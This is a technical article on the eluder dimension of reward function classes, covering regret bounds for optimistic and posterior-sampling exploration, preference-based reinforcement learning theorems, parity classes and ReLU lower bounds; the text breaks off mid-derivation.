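# Eluder dimension of neural network reward classes, and whether it stays finite

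## What the eluder dimension measures and how it enters a regret bound

The eluder dimension measures the complexity of a class of functions. It counts how many times, in the worst case, a learner who knows a function's values at earlier inputs can still be badly wrong about its value at the next one. Russo and Van Roy (2013) introduced it in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* for bandit problems, in which an algorithm must choose well among many options while still learning what each is worth. Theorists have since applied it to reinforcement learning and to learning from human preferences. A typical theorem in these areas covers a "general" class of reward functions, provided that the class has a small eluder dimension. Whether neural network classes meet this condition is disputed.

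The name comes from an analogy in the 2013 paper. A politician wants to hide her position from a group of reporters, but she can't tell them anything that clearly follows from what she has already said. The eluder dimension is roughly the number of statements she can make before the reporters know her position.

### Rewards, comparisons and regret

Suppose a person sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The usual model of that choice has two parts. A reward function r gives each answer a number, and a fixed rule turns the difference of two numbers into a probability. Under the Bradley–Terry link, the rule in most common use, the person prefers a to b with probability

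σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function.

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, an advantage of 1 gives about 73%, and an advantage of 3 gives about 95%. These probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing the learner could observe.

The learner does not know r. It starts with a reward class F, which is a set of candidate functions, such as all the functions a given neural network can compute as its weights vary. The theory assumes that F contains r, an assumption called realizability. Applying the link to each candidate's reward differences gives a second set of functions, the preference class, which assign a probability to each pair of answers.

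In a bandit problem the learner acts for T rounds. In round t it picks an action and observes a noisy reward whose mean is the true function's value at that action. If a context arrives first (a prompt, or a patient's history), one can treat the context and the action together as a single input x, and the letter x has that meaning from here on. Regret is the total reward lost against always playing the best action:

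Regret(T) = Σₜ [ f*(x*ₜ) − f*(xₜ) ],

where f* is the true function, xₜ the learner's choice and x*ₜ the best choice available in round t. Regret that grows in proportion to T means that the learner never improves. If it grows like √T, the average loss per round goes to zero. In reinforcement learning the rounds come in episodes: the learner commits to a policy for τ steps, watches what happens, and revises the policy only afterwards. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, define regret there as the shortfall in value of each episode's policy, summed over episodes.

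The bandit analysis extends to comparisons. Suppose the learner compares each answer a it chooses with a fixed baseline answer b. The outcome is 1 with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)) and 0 otherwise, so it is a noisy observation of a function in the preference class. Since σ is increasing, the answer most likely to win also has the highest reward. The bandit theory then applies with the preference class in place of F, and regret measures lost win probability. Converting this to lost reward introduces a factor that depends on the slope of the link function σ.

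A nontrivial regret bound requires some restriction on F. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), a related paper by Russo and Van Roy, gives an example in which the actions are the points of the interval from 0 to 1, and each function in F equals 1 at a single point and 0 elsewhere. If that point is uniformly random, every algorithm has expected regret T, the worst possible. In a finite version with n actions, one of which has reward 1, the class has Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension 1, which usually indicates that a class is easy to learn. A learner can predict the reward of a random action well by always answering 0, but finding the rewarding action takes a number of trials proportional to n. The usual measures from supervised learning do not reflect this difficulty, so Russo and Van Roy wanted a dimension that grows with n on this example.

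### Two forms of the definition

The original definition works with pairs of functions. Fix a scale ε > 0. An input x is ε-dependent on earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if every two functions f and g in F with

√( Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ) ≤ ε

also satisfy f(x) − g(x) ≤ ε. If instead some pair nearly agrees on everything seen so far and yet differs by more than ε at x, then x is ε-independent of the earlier inputs. The eluder dimension of F at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of its predecessors. The provision about ε′ is there to make sure that the number never increases as ε grows, which the regret proof needs. The model is the dimension of a vector space, which is also the length of a longest sequence, one in which each vector is linearly independent of those before it.

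Most later work uses a simpler form due to Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*. It replaces one member of each pair by a single reference function f*, the same for the whole sequence. A sequence x₁, …, xₘ counts at scale ε if for every i there is a function fᵢ in F such that

|fᵢ(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)| > ε and Σ_{j<i} (fᵢ(xⱼ) − f*(xⱼ))² ≤ ε².

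The dimension is again the greatest length over all scales ε′ ≥ ε, usually for the worst-case reference f* in F.

The one-reference dimension is never larger than the original. If fᵢ and f* meet the two conditions, they are a pair of the kind the original definition requires, so every sequence that counts under the new definition also counts under the old one. The converse fails because the old definition allows a different pair at every step. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows that for a finite class F, the one-reference dimension is at most |F| − 1, whereas the original can be as large as the number of pairs of functions. With three functions, these limits are 2 and 3. The definition published in 2013 uses a single ε′ for the whole sequence, although Foster and colleagues describe it as letting the scale vary from one input to the next. The two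 definitions differ in the pairs they allow, not in how they treat the scale. The regret bound still holds with the one-reference dimension, because the proof only compares candidate functions with the true one.

### Two classes worked by hand

Suppose the points are 1, …, n, the functions are the thresholds f₁, …, fₙ₊₁, where fᵢ(x) is 1 if x ≥ i and 0 otherwise, and ε is below 1. The last function, fₙ₊₁, is 0 at every point. For each point i, fᵢ and fₙ₊₁ agree at 1, …, i − 1 but differ by 1 at i. Each point is therefore independent of the points before it, so the sequence 1, …, n has length n. No sequence can be longer, because a repeated point depends on its first appearance.

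A learner that could choose the order of its queries would locate the threshold in about log₂ n queries by always testing the middle of the remaining range. The eluder dimension is still n because it is defined by the least helpful order. The definition has to use that order because contexts may arrive in it, and the general analysis of an optimistic algorithm does not rule this out.

Linear functions in the plane behave differently. Let f(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩, with θ and x both of length at most 1, and let the reference be the zero function. If agreement had to be exact, two inputs in different directions would determine θ, and the eluder dimension would be 2. At a positive scale the sequence can be longer, because short inputs constrain θ only weakly. Li and colleagues give a construction, which they credit to Gaurav Mahajan and Shachar Lovett, that doubles the input at every step. For ε = 0.1,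 take inputs of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1 and parameters of 0.96, 0.48, 0.24 and 0.12, all along the first axis. Each parameter gives the value 0.12 at its own input, which is more than ε. At the earlier inputs the last function has the values 0.015, 0.03 and 0.06, whose squares add up to about 0.0047, less than ε² = 0.01. The other three functions pass the same test. Repeating the four steps along the second axis gives a sequence of length 8. Each halving of ε allows one more input per axis, so in d dimensions the length grows like d·log(1/ε).

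### Optimism

Optimism is the rule of choosing the action that looks best under the most favourable function still consistent with the data. Algorithms that follow it are called UCB algorithms, for "upper confidence bound". Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, set the method out as a template that works for any class F. In round t the learner

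- fits the past rewards by least squares, which yields an estimate f̂ₜ in F;
- forms a confidence set Fₜ, which contains every f in F with Σ_{i<t} (f(xᵢ) − f̂ₜ(xᵢ))² ≤ β;
- computes for each x the largest value Uₜ(x) and the smallest value Lₜ(x) that any function in Fₜ has at x;
- plays the action xₜ at which Uₜ is greatest.

(The confidence set here is the 2013 version; Foster and Rakhlin's differs slightly, in that it compares squared errors on the data.) The width of the confidence set at x is wₜ(x) = Uₜ(x) − Lₜ(x). As long as the true function f* is in Fₜ, the regret of the round satisfies

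f*(x*ₜ) − f*(xₜ) ≤ Uₜ(x*ₜ) − f*(xₜ) ≤ Uₜ(xₜ) − f*(xₜ) ≤ wₜ(xₜ).

The first inequality holds because Uₜ is never below f*, the second because xₜ maximises Uₜ, and the third because f* is never below Lₜ. The final bound no longer involves the best action x*ₜ. It depends only on the width at xₜ, which is the learner's uncertainty about the action it took and is about to get data on. The regret in a round can therefore be large only if this width is large, and in that case the observation is informative.

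The same bound holds on average for posterior sampling (Thompson sampling), which draws a function from the learner's current beliefs and plays the best action for that function. Given the history, the sampled action and the truly best action have the same distribution, so Uₜ has the same average at both. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* uses this to derive a regret bound that holds for every choice of confidence sets, since the algorithm never uses them.

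The number β has to be large enough to keep f* inside the set. For a single candidate f, Russo and Van Roy show that with probability at least 1 − δ its squared error on the data exceeds that of f* by at least

½ Σ_{i<t} (f(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ))² − 4η² log(1/δ)

in all rounds at once, where η measures the size of the noise. To cover N candidates simultaneously one replaces log(1/δ) by log(N/δ). The least-squares estimate f̂ₜ has an error no greater than that of f*, so its total squared distance from f* on the past inputs is at most 8η² log(N/δ), and this is the value to give β. For an infinite class N is the uniform covering number, the fewest functions such that every member of F is within a small distance α of one of them at every input. The approximation adds a term to β that vanishes when α is of order 1/t². With β set in this way, f* stays in the confidence set throughout with probability at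 least 1 − 2δ.

### Counting the rounds with large width

It remains to bound the sum of the widths wₜ(xₜ), and here the eluder dimension comes in. Write d for its value at scale ε. Russo and Van Roy prove that, whatever actions the learner takes, the number of rounds in which the width exceeds ε is at most

(4β/ε² + 1)·d.

Suppose the width at xₜ exceeds ε. Then two functions in Fₜ differ by more than ε at xₜ. Each is within √β of f̂ₜ on the past data, so by the triangle inequality their squared differences on that data add up to at most 4β. Let xₜ be ε-dependent on K disjoint groups of past inputs. On each group, the squared differences between the two functions must add up to more than ε², since otherwise dependence would force the functions to agree at xₜ to within ε. Hence Kε² < 4β, so an input with width greater than ε is ε-dependent on fewer than 4β/ε² disjoint groups.

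The other fact comes from a packing argument. Given any sequence of m inputs, we set up K bins, with K just below m/d, and put one of the first K inputs in each. We then add each later input, in order, to a bin whose contents it is independent of. Each bin can hold at most d inputs, because its contents form a sequence of the kind that the eluder dimension measures. The bins therefore hold at most Kd < m inputs in total, so some input must depend on every bin, and hence on at least m/d − 1 disjoint groups of earlier inputs.

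This implies that, among the m rounds in which the width exceeded ε, at least one depends on at least m/d − 1 groups. Every such round depends on fewer than 4β/ε² groups, so m/d − 1 is at most 4β/ε². Rearranging gives the bound m ≤ d(4β/ε² + 1).

To get from a count to a sum, sort the widths from largest to smallest. If the k-th largest exceeds ε, then k is at most (4β/ε² + 1)·d, and solving for ε shows that the k-th largest width is at most √(4βd/(k − d)) once k is greater than d. Adding these up over T rounds gives

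Regret(T) ≤ 1/T + C·min(d, T) + 4√(dβT),

where C is the largest possible reward and d is now the eluder dimension at a scale no finer than 1/T². Since β is of order log N, the leading term is of order √(d · log N · T).

Under the root, the log covering number sets how wide the confidence set must be to contain the true reward function. This is the ordinary statistical problem of overfitting, which also arises with passively collected data. The eluder dimension limits how often a confidence set that fits all the past data can still be wide at the next action. It can be huge even when the log covering number is small. In the example where only one of n actions gives a reward, log N is only log n, but the eluder dimension is about n. With a million actions, log n is about 14, but the bound, ignoring constants, is no better than the trivial bound T until about 14 million rounds have passed.

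The scale at which one evaluates the dimension also matters. Foster and Rakhlin, using the one-reference form, state the bound for a finite class as the minimum over ε of

√(d(ε) · T · log(|F|/δ)) + εT,

up to a constant factor, which permits a much coarser scale than 1/T². For a class whose dimension grows like log(1/ε) the choice hardly makes a difference. If the dimension grows like (1/ε)^p, the best trade-off gives regret of order T^((p+1)/(p+2)), ignoring logarithms. The exponent is still below 1, but for large p it is so close to 1 that the guarantee has little practical content.

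In episodic problems the count changes only slightly. The confidence set stays fixed during an episode, so the learner may encounter the same uncertainty up to τ times before the set is updated, and Osband and Van Roy obtain 4β/ε² + τ in place of 4β/ε² + 1. Their regret bound has the same square-root form, with one such term for the reward function and one for the transition function.

A small eluder dimension guarantees low regret, but a large one does not prove that regret must be high. Foster, Kakade and colleagues note in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) that a bounded eluder dimension is sufficient but not necessary for efficient learning, and that the dimension plays no fundamental part in determining the best achievable regret. A partial exception arises when the best action beats all others by a fixed gap and an adversary chooses the contexts. In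 that setting, an optimistic algorithm has regret that grows only logarithmically in T, with the eluder dimension as a factor, and Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve such regret unless a weaker variant of the dimension is bounded.

### The classical upper bounds

If the number of inputs is finite, the eluder dimension is at most that number, because every input depends on itself. This bound holds for any F, but it is too large to be useful when the inputs are sentences or images.

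For linear functions f(x) = ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩ with d known features, the dimension is at most of order d·log(R/ε), where R is the largest length of θ times the largest length of φ(x). Li and colleagues give a careful version of the proof. (The 2013 statement leaves out the length of the features.) The argument follows the determinant of the matrix

V = λI + Σⱼ φ(xⱼ)φ(xⱼ)ᵀ, with λ = ε²/(4R²) when the features have length at most 1,

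which grows as the inputs cover more directions. Each input that is ε-independent of its predecessors multiplies the determinant by at least 3/2. But the features have bounded length, so after m inputs the determinant is at most λ^d·(1 + 4mR²/(dε²))^d. Together these give (3/2)^(m/d) ≤ 1 + (m/d)·4R²/ε². The left side is exponential in m/d and the right side linear, which forces m/d to be of order log(R/ε). The doubling construction shows that the rate is correct, although the constants are loose: for the plane at ε = 0.1 the explicit bound is about 74, and the sequence worked out above has length 8. Since log N for linear functions is also of order d·log(1/ε), the regret is of order d√T up to logarithms, which matches the best bounds from analyses made specially for linear bandits.

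The result extends to quadratic functions of p features, because these are linear in the p² pairwise products of the features. Osband and Van Roy get a dimension of order p² for them, again up to logarithmic factors. Polynomials of any fixed degree work the same way.

A generalized linear model (GLM) passes a linear function through a fixed increasing function g, so that f(x) = g(⟨θ, φ(x)⟩). Bradley–Terry preferences with linear rewards are an example: g is the sigmoid, and the features of a pair are φ(a) − φ(b). Suppose that the slope of g lies between μ and L on the range in use. The eluder dimension is then at most of order

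(L²/μ²) · d · log(RL/ε).

The extra factor arises because two functions that nearly agree on the past data may have inner products that differ by up to 1/μ times as much, while a difference of ε at the new input requires a difference of only ε/L in the inner product. Each independent input is therefore guaranteed to multiply the determinant by at least 1 + μ²/(2L²), compared with 3/2 in the linear case, so there can be about L²/μ² times as many such inputs before the determinant reaches its upper bound. The regret bound takes the square root of this factor, which gives L/μ. For the sigmoid, L is 1/4, and μ is positive whenever rewards are bounded, though it shrinks as their range widens.

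If the slope of g can be zero, then μ = 0 and the bound is infinite. This happens with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(z, 0) used in many neural networks, because it is flat for all negative z. On the flat part, an observation shows only that the inner product is not positive, so two very different parameters can give identical outputs on all past inputs. Li and colleagues show that the eluder dimension of a single ReLU neuron grows exponentially with the dimension of the input, so the problem is not only in the proof of the bound.

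## The view that a small eluder dimension is a broad enough assumption

Assuming a small eluder dimension can be worthwhile even though it excludes some classes, such as a single ReLU neuron. It lets theorists prove one preference-learning guarantee for every class that meets the condition. In the linear case, the general guarantee is very close to the known lower bounds. The condition also provably admits classes that no GLM of manageable size can represent.

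### From linear scores to general preferences

Most of the theorems concern a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In each episode the learner runs two policies for H steps, and each produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. A person then marks the better trajectory, so the learner gets one bit per pair and no rewards for single steps. For a language model, an action could be the next word and a trajectory a complete answer.

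Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, analysed a linear version of this problem. They describe each trajectory by d known features, let its score be an unknown linear function of those features, and apply the Bradley–Terry link to the scores. The features may depend on the whole trajectory, so the score need not be a sum of per-step rewards. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, the regret bound is of order S·H·d·√T up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states. If the transitions are unknown, the bound still grows like √T and still grows with S, so it is of little use when the states are pieces of text.

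Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, removed both the linearity assumption and the dependence on the number of states. Let p(u, v) be the probability that the person prefers trajectory u to trajectory v. They assume that p lies in a known class of functions with p(u, v) + p(v, u) = 1, that the transition probabilities also lie in a known class, and that both classes have bounded eluder dimension. They also assume that some policy π* wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. These assumptions don't require a reward function, and preferences among the other policies can be cyclic, so in this respect they are broader than the Bradley–Terry model.

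Their algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning, builds a least-squares confidence set for p as in the bandit case, with pairs of trajectories as inputs. It discards a policy if another policy would beat it more than half the time even after adding the widths in the first policy's favour. It then runs the two remaining policies whose comparison is most uncertain.

This last step lets us bound the loss in terms of the width, as optimism did in the bandit proof. Suppose for simplicity that the learner knows the transitions, and let w(π, π′) be the average width over comparisons between policies π and π′. With high probability π* is never discarded. If π also remains, its estimated chance of beating π* is at least ½ − w(π, π*), so its true chance is at least ½ − 2w(π, π*). But the algorithm runs the two remaining policies whose pair has the greatest width. The loss from each is therefore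 at most twice the width of that pair, a bound that no longer involves the unknown π*. The counting argument for large widths then applies to the comparisons the learner made.

Over K episodes the regret, measured in win probability, is at most of order

√(d_trans · H · K · log N_trans) + √(d_pref · K · log N_pref),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d_trans and d_pref are the eluder dimensions of the transition class and the preference class at scale 1/K, and N_trans and N_pref are their uniform covering numbers at the same scale. The sum has the same shape as the bound of Osband and Van Roy for numeric rewards, with preferences in place of the reward function.

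When preferences are linear in d₁ known features and transition probabilities are linear in d₂ known features (a linear mixture model), the bound becomes d₂√(HK) + d₁√K. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than (d₁ + d₂)√K in this case, so the general theorem is within a factor of √H of the best possible rate. They also extend the method to episodes in which the person compares n trajectories pairwise, which lowers the preference term by a factor of √n for a fixed number of trajectories. These guarantees are purely statistical. With feedback on whole trajectories, the best policy may depend on the entire history, and they acknowledge that their algorithm is computationally inefficient.

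### Asking fewer questions

*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) replaces the search over policies with Thompson sampling. In each round, the learner draws a reward function and a transition model from its posterior and runs the best policy for that draw alongside the policy from the previous round. It asks a person to compare the two resulting trajectories only if the difference in reward between them would vary, on average, by more than ε across two reward functions drawn from the posterior.

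Their complexity measure is the ℓ₁ eluder dimension. It requires the absolute differences between two functions on the earlier inputs to add up to at most ε, where the original definition puts this limit on the root of the summed squares. If the absolute differences add up to at most ε, then the squares add up to at most ε². Every sequence that counts for the ℓ₁ version thus also counts for the original, and the ℓ₁ dimension is never larger. Wu and Sun apply it to differences in reward between two trajectories, because comparisons cannot reveal the reward of a single trajectory. Their bound on the regret, averaged over the learner's prior beliefs, is of order

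T·ε + H²·d₁(P)·√(T · log N_P) + κ·d₁(R)·√(T · log N_R).

In this formula, d₁(P) and d₁(R) are the ℓ₁ dimensions of the transition models and the reward differences at scale 1/T. N_P and N_R are bracketing numbers, which are similar to covering numbers, and κ is the curvature constant of the link function.

The weaker condition can lead to a larger bound, because the dimension is now outside the square root. For linear rewards with d features, both the dimension and log N_R are of order d, so the last term grows like d^(3/2), while the corresponding term in Chen and colleagues' bound grows like d. The ℓ₁ version therefore helps most with classes whose ℓ₁ dimension is much smaller than the usual one.

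The threshold ε sets the trade-off between regret and the number of questions. If ε = T^(−b) for some b up to ½, regret is of order T^(1−b) and the number of questions is of order T^(2b), ignoring other factors. Over a million rounds, b = ¼ gives a regret of about 32,000 with 1,000 questions, while b = ½ gives a regret of 1,000 but requires a question in every round. No algorithm can improve on this trade-off in its dependence on T. For linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions are both linear in known features, Wu and Sun also give a polynomial-time algorithm with a worst-case guarantee, though its regret grows like d³√T.

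The eluder dimension plays a smaller role in the one-step problem. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) lets an adversary choose the contexts. In each round, the learner picks two of A actions and decides whether to query which is better. The paper's algorithm, AURORA, keeps the set of functions that fit the past answers and lists the best action under each one. If the list has only one action, AURORA plays it without a query. Otherwise it queries two actions drawn from the list, uniformly at first and later with more weight on actions that seem close to the best.

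Suppose that in every context the best action beats all others by at least Δ. The regret is then at most of order

min{ √(A·T·β), A²β²·d(Δ)/Δ },

where d(Δ) is the eluder dimension at scale Δ, and β is of order log |F| for a finite class. Only the second bound involves the eluder dimension. The first needs just a method that predicts the answers well as they arrive, together with a small number of actions. The second is smaller once T exceeds A³β³d(Δ)²/Δ². If A, β and d(Δ) are all 10 and Δ is 0.1, that takes ten billion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound on the number of questions is the smaller of T and this same quantity, so it guarantees no saving before that point either. For this problem, then, a small eluder dimension improves the guarantee over very long runs, but learning is possible without it.

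### Value functions and whole trajectories

Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, use value functions instead of a class of transition models. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A value function Q gives the expected future reward of taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. The true Q satisfies the Bellman equation, meaning that its value at one step equals the immediate reward plus the expected value of the best action at the next step. The Bellman residual of a candidate Q is the amount by which it violates this equation. The Bellman eluder dimension is, roughly, the eluder dimension of these residuals, with distributions over states and actions as the inputs.

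If d is this dimension at scale 1/√T, their regret bound is of order κ·H·√(d · T · log N), where N is again a bracketing number. Because posterior sampling averages over candidates, d and N are measured on a "completed" class that contains every posterior the algorithm might reach, rather than on the original class F. This causes no problem for linear functions, because their averages are also linear. But it can make the bound useless for finite classes, which are the easiest case for most other theorems. T binary answers have 2^T possible outcomes, each of which may lead to a different posterior, so log N can be as large as T log 2, and the regret bound is then linear in T. Feng and Fu leave open which further classes survive completion, and their main analysis assumes the transitions are known. They also give κ = 2 for the sigmoid, which can't be right, since the sigmoid's slope never exceeds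 1/4. Wu and Sun give 2 + e^H + e^(−H) for rewards between 0 and 1 at each step.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) presents a method that turns comparisons into approximate rewards and passes them to an existing reward-based algorithm, so guarantees for classes of low Bellman eluder dimension also apply when learning from preferences. The results bound the number of samples needed to find a good policy, but not the regret during learning.

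The most recent general theorem comes from Mao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, where PbRL means preference-based reinforcement learning. They argue that earlier analyses fail to treat together the two features that make this feedback hard to use: it arrives only at the end of a trajectory, and it is only a comparison. Their Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension (DEED) measures the difficulty that the two create jointly. When the DEED is bounded, a simple algorithm called Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning has regret of order √T under general function approximation. For linear MDPs with d features the DEED is of order dH, and the regret is of order

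d·H·√T · max(H^(3/2), 1/κ),

where κ, unlike in the other papers, sits in the denominator. Apart from the factors of H and κ, this is close to the best rate for linear MDPs with numeric rewards. The framework also reproduces the best known bounds for dueling bandits (one-step problems with comparisons) and for problems in which the learner sees only a total reward at the end. Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numeric rewards. The linear calculation supports this for linear MDPs. For a richer class it depends on how large the DEED is.

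### Which classes qualify

Each theorem applies to any class that meets its condition. The classes for which the papers say that the condition holds are much narrower.

| Work | Condition | Concrete classes | Any neural network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Logistic preferences over known features | Linear scores | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Bounded eluder dimension of preferences and transitions | Linear and generalized linear preferences; linear mixture transitions | No |
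| Wu and Sun | Bounded ℓ₁ eluder dimension of reward differences and transitions | Linear, generalized linear and kernel functions, named without proof | No |
| Sekhari and colleagues | Bounded eluder dimension at the scale of the gap | The same three, named without proof; dueling bandits with few actions | No |
| Feng and Fu | Bounded Bellman eluder dimension after completion | Linear value functions | No |
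| Mao and colleagues | Bounded DEED | Linear MDPs | None named in the abstract |

No neural network class appears in the table, and the bounds become exponential in the input dimension for a class of ReLU networks. Work from 2026 extends the list, but to similar classes. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) bounds a version of the eluder dimension for preferences that depend, through a link function, on products of one answer's features with the other's. These preferences need not come from a reward function, but they are still generalized linear in the products. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) proves sublinear regret for kernel classes, which can be infinite-dimensional.

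Defenders of the assumption can reasonably reply that the theorems require the features to be known but place almost no restriction on where they come from. One can freeze a pretrained neural network and learn only a linear final layer. With a Bradley–Terry link, the result is a GLM, and the guarantees apply as long as the frozen features can express the true reward.

If the network outputs d = 4,096 features, a regret bound of d√K over K comparisons falls below the trivial bound K only after d² comparisons, or about 17 million. Wu and Sun note that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, was trained on about 30,000 pieces of human feedback. If training also adjusts the earlier layers, as is common, the features are no longer fixed and the class is no longer a GLM.

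### Parities have a small eluder dimension but no small GLM

Li and colleagues proved that a function class can have a small eluder dimension without being generalized linear, which the table might lead one to doubt. If the two conditions were equivalent, the general theorems would add little to those that already existed for GLMs.

The generalized rank of a class measures how close it is to a GLM. It is the smallest k for which every input x can be given a vector φ(x) of k features, and every function f in the class a vector w(f) of k weights, such that f(x) = g(⟨w(f), φ(x)⟩) for a single nondecreasing function g. Since g may have flat stretches, it can be the ReLU. If the rank is large, the class cannot be written as a GLM with few features, whatever the choice of features and g.

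Their example is the class of parities. An input is a string of d signs, each +1 or −1. For every set S of positions, the function f_S multiplies the signs at those positions, so its value is −1 if an odd number of them are negative and +1 otherwise. There are 2^d such functions.

To bound the eluder dimension, write each sign as a bit, with 0 for +1 and 1 for −1. The input x becomes a vector of d bits, and the set S becomes a vector a with a 1 at each position in S. Arithmetic on the bits is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0; this is the field with two elements. The parity is then

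f_a(x) = (−1)^⟨a, x⟩.

Take a sequence x₁, …, x_m that counts at some scale ε below 2, with reference function f_{a*} and a function f_{aᵢ} for each i. (At scale 2 or above no sequence counts, because two parities never differ by more than 2.) At each earlier input xⱼ, the squared difference between f_{aᵢ} and the reference is either 0 or 4. Their sum is at most ε², which is less than 4, so all of them are 0. At xᵢ itself the two functions differ. In terms of bits,

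⟨aᵢ − a*, xⱼ⟩ = 0 for every j < i, and ⟨aᵢ − a*, xᵢ⟩ = 1.

If xᵢ were a sum of some of the earlier inputs, the first equation would make its product with aᵢ − a* equal to 0, which contradicts the second. Each input is therefore linearly independent of those before it. A space of d-bit vectors contains at most d independent vectors, so m ≤ d. The proof also works for the original definition, which uses pairs of functions, if we replace a* at each step with the second function of the pair. The d strings with a single −1 form a sequence of length d, so the bound is exact.

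The rank is far larger. Suppose that an increasing g represents all the parities with k features. A parity has only two values, so checking whether the inner product is above a fixed threshold recovers it. The threshold counts as one more feature, so k + 1 features can separate the +1s of every parity from its −1s with a plane. Li and colleagues cite a well-known result that such a separation needs at least 2^(d/2) dimensions, so k is at least 2^(d/2) − 1.

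For d = 40, the eluder dimension is 40, while any GLM for the class needs more than a million features. The log of the number of parities is about 0.7·d, so the general regret bound is of order d√T, whereas a regret analysis that treats the class as a GLM must use a dimension of at least a million.

### Whether this matters for reward functions

The theorem provides a counterexample, which is enough to show that the eluder results are more than GLM results restated. But nobody fits parities to human preferences. A parity over 20 attributes of an answer flips whenever any one of them changes, and human judgements don't behave like that. A supporter of the broad-assumption view must also show that some of the additional classes resemble rewards.

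Parities over a few positions can plausibly occur in rewards. For example, a reader might like a formal answer to a formal question and a casual answer to a casual one, and this preference is the product of two signs. A parity over two of d positions is linear in the pairwise products of the signs. With d = 40 there are 780 such products, so these parities form a linear class with 780 features. Their eluder dimension is at most 40, which makes the general theorem better than the linear one by a moderate factor. For parities over any fixed number of positions, the number of products grows only polynomially in d. The exponential separation comes from parities over many positions, which are implausible as rewards.

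Li and colleagues also give evidence that the parities are not an isolated case. They prove that for every N there is a class on N inputs whose eluder dimension is 4 and whose rank is at least of order N^(1/9)/log N. The proof counts classes and shows that there are more with eluder dimension 4 than with small rank, so some must have a large rank. This suggests that GLMs are a minority among the classes with small eluder dimension, but it is weak evidence about rewards. The proof gives no explicit class, and the bound grows so slowly that, ignoring constants, a billion billion inputs guarantee a rank of only about 2. The eluder dimension is also 4 only relative to one fixed reference function, so a regret bound follows only if that function is the true one. Li and colleagues conjecture that a version of the result holds for all reference functions. A class with a small eluder dimension and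 a large rank that someone has fitted to preference data would be more persuasive, but none of these papers contains one.

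## The view that neural rewards are hard to learn, and the ReLU lower bounds

Parities have a small eluder dimension, although no GLM with few features can represent them. A single ReLU neuron with d inputs is the opposite case, since it is a GLM with d + 1 features but its eluder dimension is exponential in d. One view is that the dimension is large because the learning problem is hard. A neural reward function can be positive in a tiny region and zero everywhere else, and then no algorithm can find the good actions quickly. Dong, Yang and Ma (2022) argue in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* that finding the best action is statistically intractable even for a network with one neuron.

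This view rests on two claims, and the same geometric construction proves both. The first is that the class has a long eluder sequence, which is a property of the functions alone. The second is that every algorithm for the learning problem needs exponentially many observations.

### A neuron that is zero almost everywhere

Let the inputs be the points of the unit ball in d dimensions, and let the class consist of the functions

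f(x) = relu(⟨θ, x⟩ + b), with ‖θ‖² + b² ≤ R².

The bias b lets the neuron stay off over nearly the whole ball. Take a unit vector u and a height h between 0 and 1, and set

f_u(x) = relu(⟨u, x⟩ − (1 − h)).

Within the ball, ⟨u, x⟩ equals 1 at x = u and is smaller everywhere else. So f_u reaches its maximum, h, at u and is zero wherever ⟨u, x⟩ is at most 1 − h. The region where f_u is positive is a cap, the piece of the ball cut off by a hyperplane at depth h.

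Now take N unit vectors u₁, …, u_N with ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩ ≤ 1 − h whenever i ≠ j. Use the zero function as the reference, which is in the class because θ and b can both be zero. The function for uᵢ differs from the reference by h at uᵢ and is zero at every other vector in the list, so its squared differences on the earlier inputs sum to 0. The list is therefore an eluder sequence of length N at every scale below h. The order of the list doesn't matter, because each function is also zero at the later inputs. The star number requires this stronger agreement, so it is also at least N.

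For a given scale ε and weight limit R, we set the height to h = √2·ε/R. The parameters of f_u have squared length 1 + (1 − h)², which is less than 2, so the class also contains f_u multiplied by slightly more than R/√2. The multiplied function exceeds ε at u and is still zero at the other vectors.

### Counting the caps

We still need to find how large N can be. We pick unit vectors one at a time, each with an inner product of at most 1 − h with all those already picked, and stop when no further vector fits. Every unit vector then has an inner product greater than 1 − h with some picked vector, since otherwise we could have added it. So the caps of angular radius φ around the picked vectors, where cos φ = 1 − h, cover the whole sphere. If each cap covers a fraction s of the sphere's surface, there must be at least 1/s of them.

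The fraction has an exact formula, which *Truly Optimal Euclidean Spanners* (2019) uses for a similar count:

s = ½ · I_x((d − 1)/2, ½), with x = sin²φ.

Here I_x(a, ½) is the regularized incomplete beta function. It is the integral of t^(a−1)·(1 − t)^(−1/2) from 0 to x, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1. Substituting t = xy in the first integral shows that I_x(a, ½) is at most x^a. Since sin²φ = 1 − (1 − h)² is less than 2h, we get s ≤ ½·(2h)^((d−1)/2), and therefore

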